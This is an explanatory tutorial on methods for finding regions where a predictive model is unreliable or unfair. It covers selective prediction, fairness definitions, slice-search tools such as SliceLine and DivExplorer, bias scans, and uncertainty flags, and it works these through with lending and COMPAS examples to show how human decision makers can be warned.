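# Finding Where a Model's Predictions Are Unreliable or Unfair, to Warn Human Decision Makers

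## What it means for predictions to fail in a region

A predictive model uses recorded facts about a case to predict something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a breathless patient has pneumonia. Often a loan officer or doctor sees the prediction and then makes the decision. Researchers call this AI-assisted decision making. A model that is accurate on average can still predict poorly for particular kinds of cases, or treat men and women differently in some of them, and the decision maker can't tell this from a single prediction. Machine learning researchers have built methods to find these kinds of cases, so that someone can warn the decision maker or hand them the case. Much of the founding work dates from 2017 to 2023.

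An expert who gets advice from an AI has to know when to rely on it, a difficulty raised in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021). Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, point out that advice often hurts in practice, even though people could in theory ignore it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, measured this effect with 259 clinicians who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. On a set of diagnoses that the model had mostly got wrong, the clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without the model and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. People need some idea of where the model goes wrong to achieve appropriate reliance, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes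 as intervening on wrong outputs while trusting the system where it works well.

### Regions, slices and flags

In this section, x is the recorded facts about a case, y is the true outcome, and h is the *base model*, the model whose failures we want to find. Its prediction is h(x). A *region*, G, is a subset of possible inputs. It can be a rule (self-employed applicants under 25), a neighbourhood (every X-ray close enough to a chosen one) or a score threshold (every case on which the model's confidence is below 0.7). The cases in a dataset that fall in G form a *slice*. A slice contains only past cases, but decision makers need warnings about new ones.

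The model's error rate in a region is

err(G) = Pr[ h(X) ≠ Y | X ∈ G ]

and G is an *unreliable region* when err(G) is clearly higher than the error rate over all cases. Estimating it takes *held-out data*, meaning labelled cases that played no part in training the model. A model can come close to memorising its training cases, so its record on them is too flattering. A *flag* is a mark on a case or region saying that the model may be unreliable or unfair there.

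A region is useful as a warning only if we can tell whether a new case belongs to it without already knowing the correct answer. The set of all cases a model got wrong doesn't meet this condition. Any imperfect model has an error rate of 100% on that set, and *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to show why it is unreasonable to demand fairness for every conceivable subgroup. The paper instead fixes a limited family of definable groups beforehand and considers only the large ones.

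### A weak region inside a good average

Suppose a lender tests a model on 10,000 held-out loan applications and finds it right on 9,200 of them, or 92%. Five hundred of the 10,000 applicants have less than a year of credit history, and the model is right on 300 of them, or 60%. On the other 9,500 it is right 8,900 times, or 93.7%.

The newcomers make up 5% of the cases but account for 200 of the 800 errors, a quarter of the total. A loan officer who knows only the overall accuracy of 92% will trust a prediction about a newcomer far more than they should. That figure is unlikely to alert anyone to the problem, because leaving the newcomers out of the test would raise it by less than two points.

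A region's accuracy can also look normal while the errors fall unfairly on one group. Another region in the lender's data might contain 1,000 applications from self-employed people, half from women and half from men, with the same number of good borrowers in each half.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 500 | 500 |
| Would repay | 300 | 300 |
| Would repay, but the model says refuse | 38 | 2 |
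| Would default | 200 | 200 |
| Would default, but the model says approve | 2 | 38 |
| Correct predictions | 460 (92%) | 460 (92%) |

The model is right about 92% of the people in the region, and its accuracy is the same for women and men. Yet women receive 38 of the 40 wrongful refusals, and men receive nearly all the loans that should not have been made. A search for low accuracy would miss this, even if it checked each sex separately. This is an *unfair region*: people who differ in a *protected attribute* (a trait such as race or sex that should not by itself change the decision) but are otherwise similar get different predictions or error rates. The region of credit newcomers could be unreliable without being unfair between the sexes, if the model misjudges men and women there equally often and in the same direction. Finding both kinds of failure requires separate searches with different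 measures.

### Equal rates, or like treatment for like people

*Group fairness* compares rates across groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, set out the common versions. Let A be the protected attribute, and let h(x) = 1 mean "approve". Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

Pr[ h(X) = 1 | A = 0 ] = Pr[ h(X) = 1 | A = 1 ]

Among the self-employed applicants the rates are 53% for women and 67% for men, so the model fails. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison only among people who would in fact repay:

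Pr[ h(X) = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1 ] = Pr[ h(X) = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1 ]

Here the figures are 87% and 99%. Equalised odds is stricter because it also requires equal approval rates among those who would default. In the example, those rates are 1% for women and 19% for men.

Hardt and colleagues prefer fairness criteria that take the true outcome into account. Demographic parity lets a lender approve good borrowers in one group and bad ones in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each group. It also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the two groups repay at different rates. Equalised odds always permits a perfect predictor, but it requires trustworthy records of the outcome, and a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

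All these measures depend on which groups one compares. Kearns and colleagues imagine a population split evenly by race and by sex, and a model that approves only black men and white women. The model approves half of each race and half of each sex, so it would pass a check on either attribute alone, even though it approves no black women. This is the main reason for looking at smaller regions.

*Individual fairness* starts from pairs of people. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require that any two people who are similar for the task at hand get similar treatment. They suppose a distance d(x, x′) between people, running from 0 for identical to 1 for wholly unlike. If p(x) is the probability that the model approves person x, then for every pair

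| p(x) − p(x′) | ≤ d(x, x′)

Two applicants at distance 0.05 may differ in their chance of approval by at most five percentage points. The weak spot is the distance measure d. Dwork and colleagues call access to such a measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and they imagine a regulator or a civil rights organisation publicly proposing one. Someone has to decide whether a gap in employment makes two applicants dissimilar, which is partly a moral question.

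Satisfying individual fairness does not guarantee group fairness. In an example from the same paper, a protected group makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores, compared with 10% of everyone else. A lender that treats people with similar scores similarly will offer most of the protected group its worse terms. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the score is a fair measure of how similar people are, which no calculation on the lender's data can settle. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) reports the criticism that tuning a model to a group measure invites cherry-picking, in which predictions are changed to produce the right group totals whether or not they make sense for the people concerned.

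The two ideas are more useful together for warning a decision maker. A gap in group rates inside a region shows a problem with the model's predictions for self-employed applicants, for example, and comparing similar people indicates which individual applicants' predictions may be affected.

### Coverage and selective risk

A model can *abstain* in an unreliable region, or "reject" the case, meaning it withholds its prediction and a person decides unaided. Researchers describe this with a second function, g. When g(x) = 1, the model gives its prediction, h(x), and when g(x) = 0, it abstains. Often g is a threshold on the model's confidence, but it can also be the rule "abstain if x is in G".

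Two quantities sum up the result, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard definitions. *Coverage* is the share of cases on which the model still gives a prediction:

φ(g) = E[ g(X) ]

*Selective risk* is the average loss on those cases:

R(h, g) = E[ ℓ(h(X), Y) · g(X) ] / φ(g)

Here ℓ is the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the error rate on the answered cases. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes this form as widely adopted. To estimate selective risk on held-out data, one replaces the expectations with averages.

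In the lender's case, abstaining on all 500 credit newcomers reduces coverage to 95% and lowers the selective risk from 8% to 6.3% (600 errors in 9,500 cases). Abstaining on 500 applications picked at random would give the same coverage but leave the risk at about 8%, so the improvement comes entirely from knowing where the errors are concentrated.

Abstaining more often usually lowers a model's error rate on the cases it answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained an image classifier that was wrong about 6.5% of the time when it answered everything. When it could skip its least confident cases, its error rate fell to 4.9% at 96% coverage and 0.9% at 79%. A designer can fix the tolerable risk and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise risk. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, describe a third option, which is to assign a penalty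 to each abstention and minimise the total penalty, though they warn that the right penalty is hard to set and depends heavily on context.

Selective risk leaves out what happens to the withheld cases. The 500 newcomers still need a decision. If the loan officers judge 75% of them correctly, the officers and the model together make 725 errors in 10,000 cases, fewer than the model's 800 alone. If the officers judge only 55% correctly, the total rises to 825, so abstaining increases errors. The break-even point is 60%, the model's accuracy in the region. Methods for "learning to defer" therefore account for the person's errors as well.

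Low selective risk also does not imply fairness. A model can reject a woman with high confidence when it would approve a similar man. The classifier built by Lenders and colleagues can therefore withhold even high-confidence predictions if they fail a fairness check, and pass them to a reviewer along with the reason.

### Three ways to use a region

The first is to *teach the person in advance*. Before using the model, the loan officer learns that it does poorly on applicants with short credit histories. Mozannar and colleagues call this onboarding, and they give each region a membership test, a plain-language description and a recommendation to use or ignore the AI's answer. The description matters most, because the officer must remember it and recognise the cases it fits. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* uses worked examples to teach this. *Teaching People LLM's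 Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) found that matching a question to a written description of a language model's failure is not trivial and can affect how well the teaching works.

Software can also *warn on a single case* by checking whether the case falls in a flagged region and, if it does, showing a mark beside the prediction, which stays visible. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) describe an imaginary university employee, Unica, who oversees an automated scoring system for doctoral applicants. She must reject everyone below a set score unless she finds something wrong with the scoring. Checking every file by hand would be slow and error-prone, so she needs a tool that flags individual scores that look unfair. With such a tool, she doesn't have to memorise the regions, and they don't need descriptions that a person could read. But if a flag comes without a reason, she has to work out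 the problem herself.

*Withholding the prediction* goes furthest, since nobody can be misled by an answer they never see, but telling people that the model has abstained still seems to influence them. Simulations of abstaining models usually assume that people then decide as they would with no model. Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption by replacing the model's wrong predictions with a message that it deferred to the clinician. Accuracy partly recovered, to 55%, but the clinicians failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, against 31% with no model, perhaps because some took the message to mean that there was nothing to find.

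### What European law requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" systems while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). A system's provider must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications of this provision on automation bias.

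The article does not mention regions or flags, and Lenders and colleagues remark that the legislation gives little detail on how oversight should take place. A list of regions where a system is known to be unreliable would be one natural way to convey its limitations. General awareness of automation bias is less useful, because it does not help the loan officer choose which prediction to doubt.

The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring and hiring. For AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except that those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August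 2030. The amendment also makes it easier to search for unfair regions, which is difficult without data on the protected attribute. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends that permission to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems.

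## Searching combinations of recorded attributes

The lender's 500 credit newcomers are easy to check once somebody thinks of them. When nobody does, software can try rules such as "age under 25 and part-time" on the columns of the held-out data. A loan officer can immediately apply such a rule to the next applicant because the application form contains all the information needed. But the search is difficult because there are so many possible rules.

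### Why there are so many rules, and how to skip most of them

A rule can fix each attribute at one of its values or leave it free. If there are ten attributes with five values each, after numbers such as age are grouped into bands, each attribute has six options, which gives 6¹⁰ − 1 rules, or about 60 million. Twenty attributes give about 3.7 quadrillion. Limiting rules to at most three conditions reduces these counts to 16,175 and 147,350, but the search then misses any region that takes more than three conditions to describe.

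A minimum slice size shortens the list without limiting the length of rules. Adding a condition to a rule can only remove cases from its slice. Suppose the lender ignores slices with fewer than 100 applicants, and only 80 applicants are both under 25 and part-time. Any longer rule containing both conditions also covers at most 80 applicants, so with ten attributes, this one count lets the lender skip 1.7 million rules. The idea comes from frequent itemset mining, which looks for items that often occur together in transactions.

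Part-time applicants as a whole may have an ordinary error rate while those under 25 have a very high one. A search therefore can't safely discard the longer versions of a rule just because the short version has an ordinary error rate. The tools differ mainly in how they deal with this.

### Slice Finder stops at the first bad slice

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, built Slice Finder to report a handful of large slices that a person can understand. It takes a model, a labelled dataset, the number of slices wanted (k) and a threshold for how bad a slice must be. For each slice S it compares the model's average loss with the average loss on all the other cases, S′:

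φ = √2 × ( loss(S) − loss(S′) ) / √( σ²(S) + σ²(S′) )

Here σ² is the variance of the losses on individual cases, so the *effect size* φ measures the gap in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the credit newcomers have an average loss of 0.40, compared with 0.063 for everyone else, and φ is 0.87. A slice must also pass a significance test, corrected for the number of slices tested.

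The search begins with rules that have one condition. Those that pass both tests go on the list, largest first, and the search never extends them. It adds a second condition to the others, then a third, until the list holds k slices. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts whether people in census data earn more than $50,000. The effect size is 0.28 for the 20,000 men and 0.33 for the 400 people with doctorates. With a threshold of 0.3, Slice Finder could report the people with doctorates and would divide the men into smaller slices.

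Chung and colleagues also tried training a decision tree on the model's mistakes. A shallow tree is easy to read, but it cuts the data into pieces that don't overlap, so it can show at most one of two overlapping bad slices.

Stopping early keeps the rules short, but it can make them too broad. *Looking for Trouble* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) used an artificial dataset with ten yes-or-no attributes and planted errors among the cases whose first three attributes were all equal. Slice Finder returned six two-condition rules, such as "a = 0 and b = 0", because these already met its effect size threshold. Only half of the cases that fit such a rule lie in the planted region, so half of the warnings would be wasted. Raising the threshold to 1.65 produced the correct three-condition rules, but a user who didn't already know the answer would have had no obvious reason to choose that value.

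### SliceLine ranks slices by one score

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, dropped the early stop. Their method gives every slice a score and is guaranteed to find the k highest. It takes a table of attributes and a list of the model's errors, one per case. If there are n cases in total and |S| of them are in the slice, then

score(S) = α × ( ē(S) / ē − 1 ) − (1 − α) × ( n / |S| − 1 )

where ē(S) is the average error in the slice and ē is the average over all cases. The first bracket rewards a high error rate, the second penalises small slices, and the weight α sets the balance. The whole dataset always scores 0, and SliceLine returns only slices that score more than that.

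The 500 newcomers have an error rate of 0.40, five times the overall rate of 0.08, so the first bracket is 5 − 1 = 4. They are a twentieth of the data, so the second bracket is 20 − 1 = 19.

| Weight α | Reward for errors | Penalty for small size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 9.5 | −7.5 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 7.6 | −5.2 |
| 0.95 | 3.8 | 0.95 | 2.85 |

The newcomers score above zero only if α is more than about 0.83, and a little algebra shows how much hangs on this choice. At α = 0.5 the score simplifies to

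½ × ( n / |S| ) × ( the slice's share of all errors − 1 )

which can never be positive, so SliceLine would return nothing at all. At α = 0.6 a slice needs more than two-thirds of all the model's errors to qualify. Sagadeeva and Boehm used 0.95 as the default in their experiments, but their pseudocode lists 0.5. There is also a Python library for the method, which de Daran (2025) documents in *Sliceline*, and the page for Sliceline's *Slicefinder* gives a default of 0.6. A lender who left that setting alone would not find the newcomers in the results.

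To avoid scoring millions of slices, SliceLine works out the best score that the longer versions of a rule could reach. A longer rule may have a higher error *rate*, but it can't contain more errors. Suppose part-time applicants account for 60 of the lender's 800 errors, the minimum size is 100 and α is 0.95. Any narrower rule about part-time applicants covers at most 60 errors and at least 100 cases. The highest score would come from 60 errors in exactly 100 cases:

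0.95 × (0.60 / 0.08 − 1) − 0.05 × (10,000 / 100 − 1) = 1.2

The newcomers already score 2.85, so if the lender wants only the worst slice, the search can drop every narrower rule about part-time applicants without processing the data again.

Pruning can greatly reduce the number of rules to evaluate. Sagadeeva and Boehm ran SliceLine on one day of click records from the advertising company Criteo, with 192 million rows. Of the 75,573,541 possible rules with one condition, only 209 met the minimum size. Those 209 could form up to 21,736 pairs, of which SliceLine had to evaluate 1,209. Searching up to six conditions took less than 45 minutes on a cluster of computers. Pruning removes fewer rules when columns are strongly correlated, because long rules then still cover many cases. On three other datasets, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop the search at three or four conditions.

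### DivExplorer lists everything above a minimum size

Pastor and colleagues prune by size alone. Their tool, DivExplorer, takes the attributes, the true outcomes, the model's predictions and a minimum size, and it returns every rule that meets that size. The user chooses which rate to study, and the score is simply the slice's *divergence* from the whole dataset:

Δ(S) = rate(S) − rate(all cases)

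For the newcomers' error rate, this is 0.40 − 0.08 = 0.32. The rate can also be the share of good borrowers whom the model refuses, so the same search can find unfair regions where accuracy is normal.

The main example in the paper is COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. COMPAS labelled 8.8% of the defendants who did not reoffend as high risk. Among those who were African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences, it labelled 30.8% as high risk.

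With the complete list, DivExplorer can measure how much each condition in a rule contributes to the divergence. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The calculation adds the rule's conditions one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the divergence changes when a given condition is added. For the group above, prior offences contributed most, followed by race, and sex contributed little.

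Adding a condition sometimes reduces the divergence. The rate of false high-risk labels was 6.2 percentage points above normal for African-American men as a whole, but only 0.9 points above for those with no prior offences. A search that stopped at "African-American men" would also put a warning on predictions for the men with no prior offences.

A complete list is too long to use as it stands, however. On census data, DivExplorer found 4,534 rules that each covered at least 5% of people. Many repeated another rule with an extra condition that hardly changed the divergence, and removing these left 40.

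Pastor and colleagues also planted a bias in a COMPAS model against people over 45 charged with misdemeanours, and asked 35 computer science students to find it. Of those who saw DivExplorer's output, 89% named the group or part of it, compared with 20% of those who saw only examples of right and wrong predictions. Most students who saw Slice Finder's output named only one of the two attributes that defined the group, because the tool had again stopped early at its default settings. Each group had only about nine students, so the percentages are imprecise. In 2023, the DivExplorer project extended the method to speech recognition models and to attributes with several levels of detail.

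### Subset scanning allows several values per attribute

The rules so far fix one value for each attribute they mention. A real region may span several values of each, as with applicants who are under 25 or over 60 and who are part-time or self-employed. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2016) describes a *bias scan* that searches such groups, allowing any set of values for each attribute. If each of four attributes has five values, there are 31 non-empty subsets per attribute and 31⁴ groups, or about 920,000. There are only 1,295 one-value rules on the same attributes.

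The scan takes predicted probabilities and true outcomes, and looks for a group in which the probabilities are consistently too low or too high. Let pᵢ be the predicted probability for person i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The scan compares two hypotheses: that the predictions are right, and that the true odds in group S are q times the predicted odds. The score measures how much better the second one fits the data, at the best value of q:

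score(S) = max over q of [ log(q) × Σ yᵢ − Σ log(1 − pᵢ + q·pᵢ) ]

with both sums over the people in S. Suppose the model gives 100 borrowers a 20% chance of default each, and 40 of them default. The best q is 2.67 and the score is 10.5. If the group had 10 borrowers and 4 defaults, the score would be 1.05. The formula therefore takes account of size without a weight that the user has to choose.

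Its mathematical form also permits a shortcut. If the other attributes are held fixed, one can sort the values of a single attribute so that the best subset is always the first few. An attribute with five values then needs five evaluations instead of 31. The scan finds the best subset for one attribute at a time and cycles through the attributes until nothing changes. It can stop at a group that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so its result, unlike SliceLine's, is approximate.

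Zhang and Neill converted the COMPAS scores into probabilities and scanned them. Among 2,085 defendants with no prior offences, the predicted rate of reoffending was 38% and the actual rate was 29%. Among those with more than five, the predicted rate was 60% and the actual rate was 72%. They then corrected for prior offences and scanned again. One group they found was women charged with misdemeanours whose COMPAS score was 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. The predicted rate for these 202 women was 38%, and the actual rate was 21%. It is hard to see why a score of 3 or 6 should matter when 4 and 5 don't, and a loan officer or judge could hardly be expected to remember such a list. A search fits noise more easily when it has more freedom in shaping groups, so the scan includes a significance test.

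A miscalibrated group can greatly distort a model's ranking. In a set of credit records, Zhang and Neill found 825 borrowers with a predicted delinquency rate of 90% and an actual rate of 79%. All of them used more than 15% of their credit limit and had made payments one month, two months, and three or more months late on separate occasions. They made up 470 of the 496 customers ranked in the riskiest 1%. After the researchers corrected the group's predicted odds, that number fell to 286.

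### Fair by race, fair by sex, unfair on the combination

The word "bias" in a bias scan means only that predictions and outcomes disagree. Finding unfair regions requires a comparison between people who differ in a protected attribute. Kearns and colleagues use the name *fairness gerrymandering* for what happened in the opening section's example, where a model approved only black men and white women. With 100 applicants in each cell, the approvals look like this:

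| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Total | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

*Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) illustrates the problem with the lawsuit *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five Black women challenged the company's seniority system. The court would not let them sue specifically on behalf of Black women, partly because it worried that the number of protected classes would multiply.

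Kearns and colleagues accept that it will multiply, and put a limit on each group's disparity after weighting it by the group's size. A model h is γ-fair for a family of groups if every group g in the family satisfies

Pr[ X ∈ g ] × | Pr[ h(X) = 1 ] − Pr[ h(X) = 1 | X ∈ g ] | ≤ γ

Black women are a quarter of the applicants, and their approval rate is 50 percentage points below the average. The product is 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125, so the model fails at any γ below 0.125. A second version applies the same calculation to false positive rates, using only people whose true outcome was negative.

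Weighting by group size has a good statistical reason, since nobody can estimate a rate reliably from a few people, but it also gives small groups less protection. Suppose a lender approves half of all applicants but nobody from a group that makes up 1% of them. The gap multiplied by the group's share is 0.005, the same as for a one-point gap affecting half the applicants. An auditor who set γ at 0.01 would pass both.

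### Why no method can promise to find every unfair group

If each group is a set of traits that its members share, twenty yes-or-no protected attributes can define about a million groups, and each further attribute doubles the number. The main obstacle is computing time rather than data. The sample needed to estimate all the rates grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, but Kearns and colleagues prove that searching for an unfair group is as hard as a well-known problem in learning theory.

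To see the link between them, suppose a model approves half of all applicants and we try to predict its decisions from protected attributes alone. If those attributes are unrelated to the decisions, no predictor can do better than a coin toss. In the table above, the predictor "refused if a black woman, otherwise approved" is right for 300 of the 400 applicants. In general, a group with a weighted disparity of γ gives a predictor that is right at least ½ + γ of the time. Conversely, a predictor that accurate gives a group with a weighted disparity of at least γ/2.

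An auditor is therefore looking for a rule that predicts the decisions slightly better than guessing, when there may be no rule that predicts them perfectly. Computer scientists call this *weak agnostic learning*. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can do it in a reasonable time on every dataset, even if the groups are simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes.

The proof concerns the worst case, so SliceLine can still search quickly when few long rules meet the minimum size, or when the user allows only three or four conditions per rule. A lender's data may be much easier to search than the worst case.

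For the same reason, researchers still use methods that lack a guarantee. If an ordinary learning method such as logistic regression can predict the decisions on a particular dataset, it also finds an unfair group. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to audit a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes. If a heuristic like this finds a group, anyone can confirm the disparity by counting, but an unfair group may still exist even if it finds nothing. A linear regression on race and sex would miss the unfairness even in the four-cell table, where neither attribute has any effect on its own, unless someone added a column for the combination.

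Hsu and colleagues asked whether auditing gets easier if the data has a known shape. They studied groups defined like a points system, where a person belongs if a weighted sum of their attributes passes a threshold. When the attributes follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and the threshold is at the centre, so each group contains half of the population, their algorithm approximates the worst-treated group to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time. If the threshold can be anywhere, then under assumptions from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can reliably tell even whether a harmed group exists. The positive result advances the theory but is of little use to the lender, because race and sex are categories and most minorities are much less than half of the population.

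### Comparing like with like, and explaining the result

An audit that searches only protected attributes can detect unfair treatment of black women but not of self-employed women, because employment status isn't a protected attribute. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) adapts subset scanning to cover such cases. Its method, Conditional Bias Scan, first uses the model's treatment of similar men to estimate how it would treat each woman if her sex made no difference. It then scans all the other attributes for the group of women whose actual treatment differs most from that estimate. In the self-employed region from the opening section, the model refuses 38 of the 300 women who would repay, compared with the 2 expected from its treatment of the men.

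The user can choose among several definitions of fairness, including equal error rates for people with the same outcome and equal outcomes for people with the same prediction. In simulations built on COMPAS data, Boxer and colleagues' method detected planted bias more accurately than Kearns and colleagues' regression-based auditor. The comparison somewhat favours Boxer and colleagues' method because they planted the bias in groups defined by sets of attribute values, the same kind of group the method searches for.

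RUMIE, short for "revealing unfair models by mining interpretable evidence", separates finding the group from describing it. Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Unfair Models by Mining Interpretable Evidence*, start with a trained model, a dataset and a list of attributes that might be involved in discrimination. They look for the group S with the highest discrimination score:

DScore(S) = Pr[ favourable | not in S ] − Pr[ favourable | in S ]

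In the four-cell table, black women score 0.67, because the model approves 200 of the other 300 applicants and none of them.

Trying every possible group would take too long, so RUMIE lets people belong to the group by degrees. A logistic regression gives each person a probability of membership based on their attributes, and the algorithm gradually adjusts the regression's weights to raise the discrimination score. It also pushes as many weights as possible to zero, which leaves a few key attributes. Finally, it trains a small decision tree to reproduce the group, and its branches become readable rules. RUMIE can use numbers such as income directly, whereas older methods based on association rules need them grouped into bands.

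A logistic regression draws a single straight boundary, so it can't isolate some groups. In the table, it could isolate black women or white men, but it couldn't put both on one side and everyone else on the other, although that grouping would score a full 1. The score also shares a weakness with demographic parity. If the attributes include past defaults, the "most discriminated" group may well be people with a record of not paying.

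### When nobody recorded the attribute that matters

All of these searches can use only the attributes recorded in the dataset. Suppose the lender had never recorded the length of applicants' credit histories. No rule could then describe the newcomers, and a search could at best find a correlated attribute, such as youth. Say 1,500 applicants are under 25, 300 of them are newcomers, and the model's accuracy doesn't otherwise depend on age. The error rate for the under-25s would be about 13%, compared with 8% overall, so a search might well report them as a mildly unreliable slice. Warnings based on that slice would be unnecessary for four out of five young applicants and would miss the 200 older newcomers.

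Banding can hide a region in a similar way. If age is recorded only as "under 40" or "40 and over", a search can't isolate a problem with predictions for people under 25. Pastor and colleagues show that finer bands never hide a divergence that coarser ones reveal. In the COMPAS data, splitting the band "more than three prior offences" in two revealed a higher rate of false high-risk labels among people with more than seven. But finer bands contain fewer people, so some will fall below the minimum size.

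The column missing from a search for unfair regions is often the protected attribute itself. A lender that doesn't know its applicants' race can't run the audit of Kearns and colleagues or a Conditional Bias Scan by race, even though its model may treat races differently through postcodes or job titles. The lender could ask a sample of past applicants for the missing information and run the search on them, but someone would first have to suspect which attribute is missing.

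## Flagging uncertain cases and cases unlike the training data

Software can also flag cases without searching for rules, by computing a score for each new case and checking whether it crosses a threshold. The flagged cases form a region, but the software doesn't describe it, so a loan officer couldn't learn in advance which cases it contains. It might include both a student with no credit history and a farmer with an irregular income. However, nobody has to guess which attributes to combine, and the approach also works on images and text.

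### Ranking cases by the model's own confidence

Most classifiers compute a probability for each possible answer and return the most likely one. The most common confidence score is that highest probability. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe how to use this score to flag uncertain cases. The designer chooses a target coverage c, computes the confidence of every held-out case, and sets the cut-off at the value that separates the least confident share, 1 − c, from the rest.

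Suppose the lender has ten held-out applications, ranked by confidence:

| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

The model is wrong on three of the ten applications. At 80% coverage, the lender withholds the two least confident predictions, and the error rate falls from 30% to 25% (two errors in eight). At 70% coverage, it falls to 14% (one in seven). The remaining error has a confidence of 0.93. Withholding it would mean also withholding three correct predictions, leaving predictions for only three of the ten applications.

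Ruggieri and Pugnana note that language models need specialised methods. These models don't choose from a short list of answers with a probability for each.

### When a model is confidently wrong

*Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2021) shows an image classifier that mislabelled an unusual shirt with a confidence of 0.94. Its training data included many ordinary shirts but hardly any like this one. Confidence usually grows with distance from the decision boundary, where the model switches from one answer to another. A case unlike anything in the training data can lie far from that boundary, so the model's confidence may be very high.

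Calibrating the model doesn't solve this. Calibration adjusts confidence scores so that, for example, predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. As Lahoti and colleagues point out, calibration generally leaves the order of the scores unchanged. If the lender withholds the least confident fifth of predictions, it will withhold the same ones before and after calibration.

A prediction can be unreliable because the outcome is noisy or because the model lacks data. Two loan applicants may fill in identical forms, and one repays while the other loses their job and defaults. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, and collecting more of the same forms won't reduce it, although asking a new question might. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from having too few similar cases in the training data, and adding more of them reduces it. Low confidence mostly identifies noisy cases near the decision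 boundary, so designers need a separate check, which Ruggieri and Pugnana call novelty rejection, to catch unfamiliar ones. One medical system they mention makes no prediction for patients younger than those in its training data.

A loan officer would benefit from knowing why a case was flagged. If the outcome is noisy, the officer's prediction will also be unreliable unless they can get more information about the applicant. If the training data includes few farmers, an officer who has dealt with many may well do better than the model.

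### The Risk Advisor predicts the model's errors

Lahoti and colleagues built the Risk Advisor to detect errors caused by noise, lack of data, or a model too simple for its task. It needs only the base model's training data and that model's predictions on the data, so it works with any classifier.

The Risk Advisor first marks each training case with z = 1 if the base model got it wrong and z = 0 otherwise. It then trains ten further models, each a collection of decision trees, to predict z from the recorded facts. Each uses a different random seed and random portions of the data. For a new case, each of the ten gives a probability p that the base model is wrong. The uncertainty in such a probability is its entropy:

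H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is one half. If p̄ is the average of the ten probabilities, then

noise = average of the ten values of H(p)

lack of data = H(p̄) − noise

risk score = p̄ + H(p̄)

The ten models tend to agree where training cases are plentiful and disagree where they are sparse, and the second formula measures this disagreement. The average error probability p̄ is meant to capture the systematic mistakes of a model that is too simple. Three imaginary cases show how the formulas behave:

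| The ten models' error probabilities | p̄ | Noise | Lack of data | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten give 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| Five give 5% and five give 95% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.50 |
| All ten give 95% | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 1.24 |

The first two cases have the same risk score for different reasons. The last case is almost certainly an error, yet it has the lowest score, because the formula adds points for uncertainty and the ten models' predictions have almost none. The score peaks when p̄ is two-thirds and falls after that, so a lender using it should also flag any case with a high p̄.

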